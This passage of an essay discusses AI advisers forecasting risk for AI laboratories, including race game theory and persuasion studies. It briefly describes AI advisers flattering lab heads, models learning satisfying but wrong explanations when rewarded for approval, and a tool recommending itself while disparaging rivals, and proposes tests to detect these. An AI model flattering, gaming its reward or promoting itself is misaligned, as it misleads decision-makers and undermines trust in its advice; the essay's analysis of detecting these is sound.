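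Developers also must not train the warning away. A company has a commercial reason to retrain a product whose answers to customers include warnings that the company's main project is too dangerous. Training could also remove these warnings by accident, if the people who rate the model's answers mark down the gloomy ones. Outside researchers could watch for this by asking each new version of a model the same questions about AI risk. A sudden fall in the stated risk, with no new evidence to explain it, would be suspicious.

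AI advisers that flatter their users are another problem. Such an adviser might tell the head of a laboratory that its safety measures are excellent because that is what the head wants to hear. Researchers could test for flattery by asking for the same forecast twice, once as the head of the laboratory and once as one of its critics. Users may make the problem worse, because Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

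#### When only one side listens

Even perfect advice may fail if rivals ignore it. For example, suppose two laboratories can each wait or race ahead. If both wait, each gains 10. If only one races, it gains 15 and the other gains nothing. If both race, each gains 5. But if either races, there is some risk of a catastrophe, in which case each would lose 100 instead. The table shows one laboratory's expected result for two levels of risk.

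| Risk if anyone races | Both wait | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 12.7 | −2 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.5 | −10 | −5.5 |

If the risk is 2%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, although both would be better off if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 10%, waiting is better if the rival also waits, but racing is still better if the rival races. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

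An adviser that convinces both laboratories that the risk is 10% can therefore allow them to wait, provided each knows the other is convinced. If it convinces only one, that laboratory will expect its rival to race and will do better to race too, despite understanding the danger. Public forecasts from a source both sides trust would help more than private advice to either. A law could also reassure each American company that the others will wait. Amodei wants coordination with China as well, since the law wouldn't bind laboratories there.

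#### Would anyone listen?

Scott Alexander doubts that AI forecasters will change much. He argues that governments already follow many policies no honest expert supports, and he sees no clear reason why one more expert would make a difference. He also says that intelligent people in the technology industry post false claims every day that they could correct by asking an AI, sometimes one they are building.

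More hopefully, he also suggests that AI systems might gradually earn public trust by making some very good predictions. Experts lost that trust after some very bad ones in the late 2010s and early 2020s. People may also accept an 11% forecast more readily from a machine, because they expect machines to be precise.

His evidence concerns public argument, where speakers usually face no consequences for being wrong. A laboratory deciding whether to delay a model has much more at stake and more reason to ask for a forecast. People also seem willing to listen once they ask. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compared 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after people received an AI recommendation without knowing how it was produced. People changed their minds more when the recommendation contradicted a belief they held strongly than when they had been unsure.

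This finding is the reverse of what we would expect if people gave every recommendation the same moderate weight. Suppose someone thinks an AI is three times as likely to say "no" when the answer is no as when it is yes. If she hears "no", her probability that the answer is yes should fall from 50% to 25%, but only from 95% to 86%. The finding is encouraging for an adviser whose job is to contradict confident leaders, although a leader whose career and budget depend on a belief may be harder to persuade.

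### Trusting the wrong adviser

An adviser that people listen to can also mislead them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The lead was still 4.1 points after the debaters had spent about eight hours studying and practising against the AI that beat them. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

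The lead seems to have come from how much information the AI could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A laboratory could similarly ask its adviser for only a probability and a few short reasons, which its staff have time to check.

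Persuasiveness would be less worrying if AI were much better at arguing for the truth than for falsehoods. Finnveden wants developers to measure and widen that gap. Jones and colleagues found an advantage for true claims only when people were already confident of their own answers.

In April 2026, Forethought named the two risks it considers most serious for AI tools of this kind. One is that developers will make a tool very good at something slightly different from finding the truth, in fields where nobody can detect the difference. For example, a model trained to explain difficult concepts may learn to give satisfying but wrong explanations if it is rewarded for the ones people like. Forethought thinks forecasting is less exposed to this risk, except at very long range, because forecasts can be checked against outcomes.

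The other risk is that people will come to rely on an untrustworthy tool and then find it hard to switch. A mediocre adviser could become popular just by being early, and then recommend itself and disparage its competitors. Its owner might also have designed it to serve a political or commercial agenda. Forethought therefore wants tools that outsiders can inspect, and suggests that organisations that can't afford to build their own could publish evaluations of other people's. Finnveden suggests that groups with different politics train their own truth-seeking systems and compare the systems' conclusions. Agreement would be evidence against political bias, but not against mistakes that all the systems share.

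An adviser on decisions about AI is especially hard to check, because acting on a forecast can remove the evidence of whether it was right. When the laboratory in the invented example is told that a run has a 42% risk, it delays the run and prevents the failure, so it never learns whether the forecast was accurate. It can check only the 2% forecasts, because those runs go ahead. Even if the true risk of each of those runs were 5%, the laboratory would have about a 36% chance of seeing no failures in the first twenty.

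The laboratory could avoid this problem by also asking for forecasts about things that will happen whether or not it delays. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before a search like that, an adviser could predict how many issues the staff will find and how many will be serious, and the laboratory could score the predictions against the results a few weeks later.
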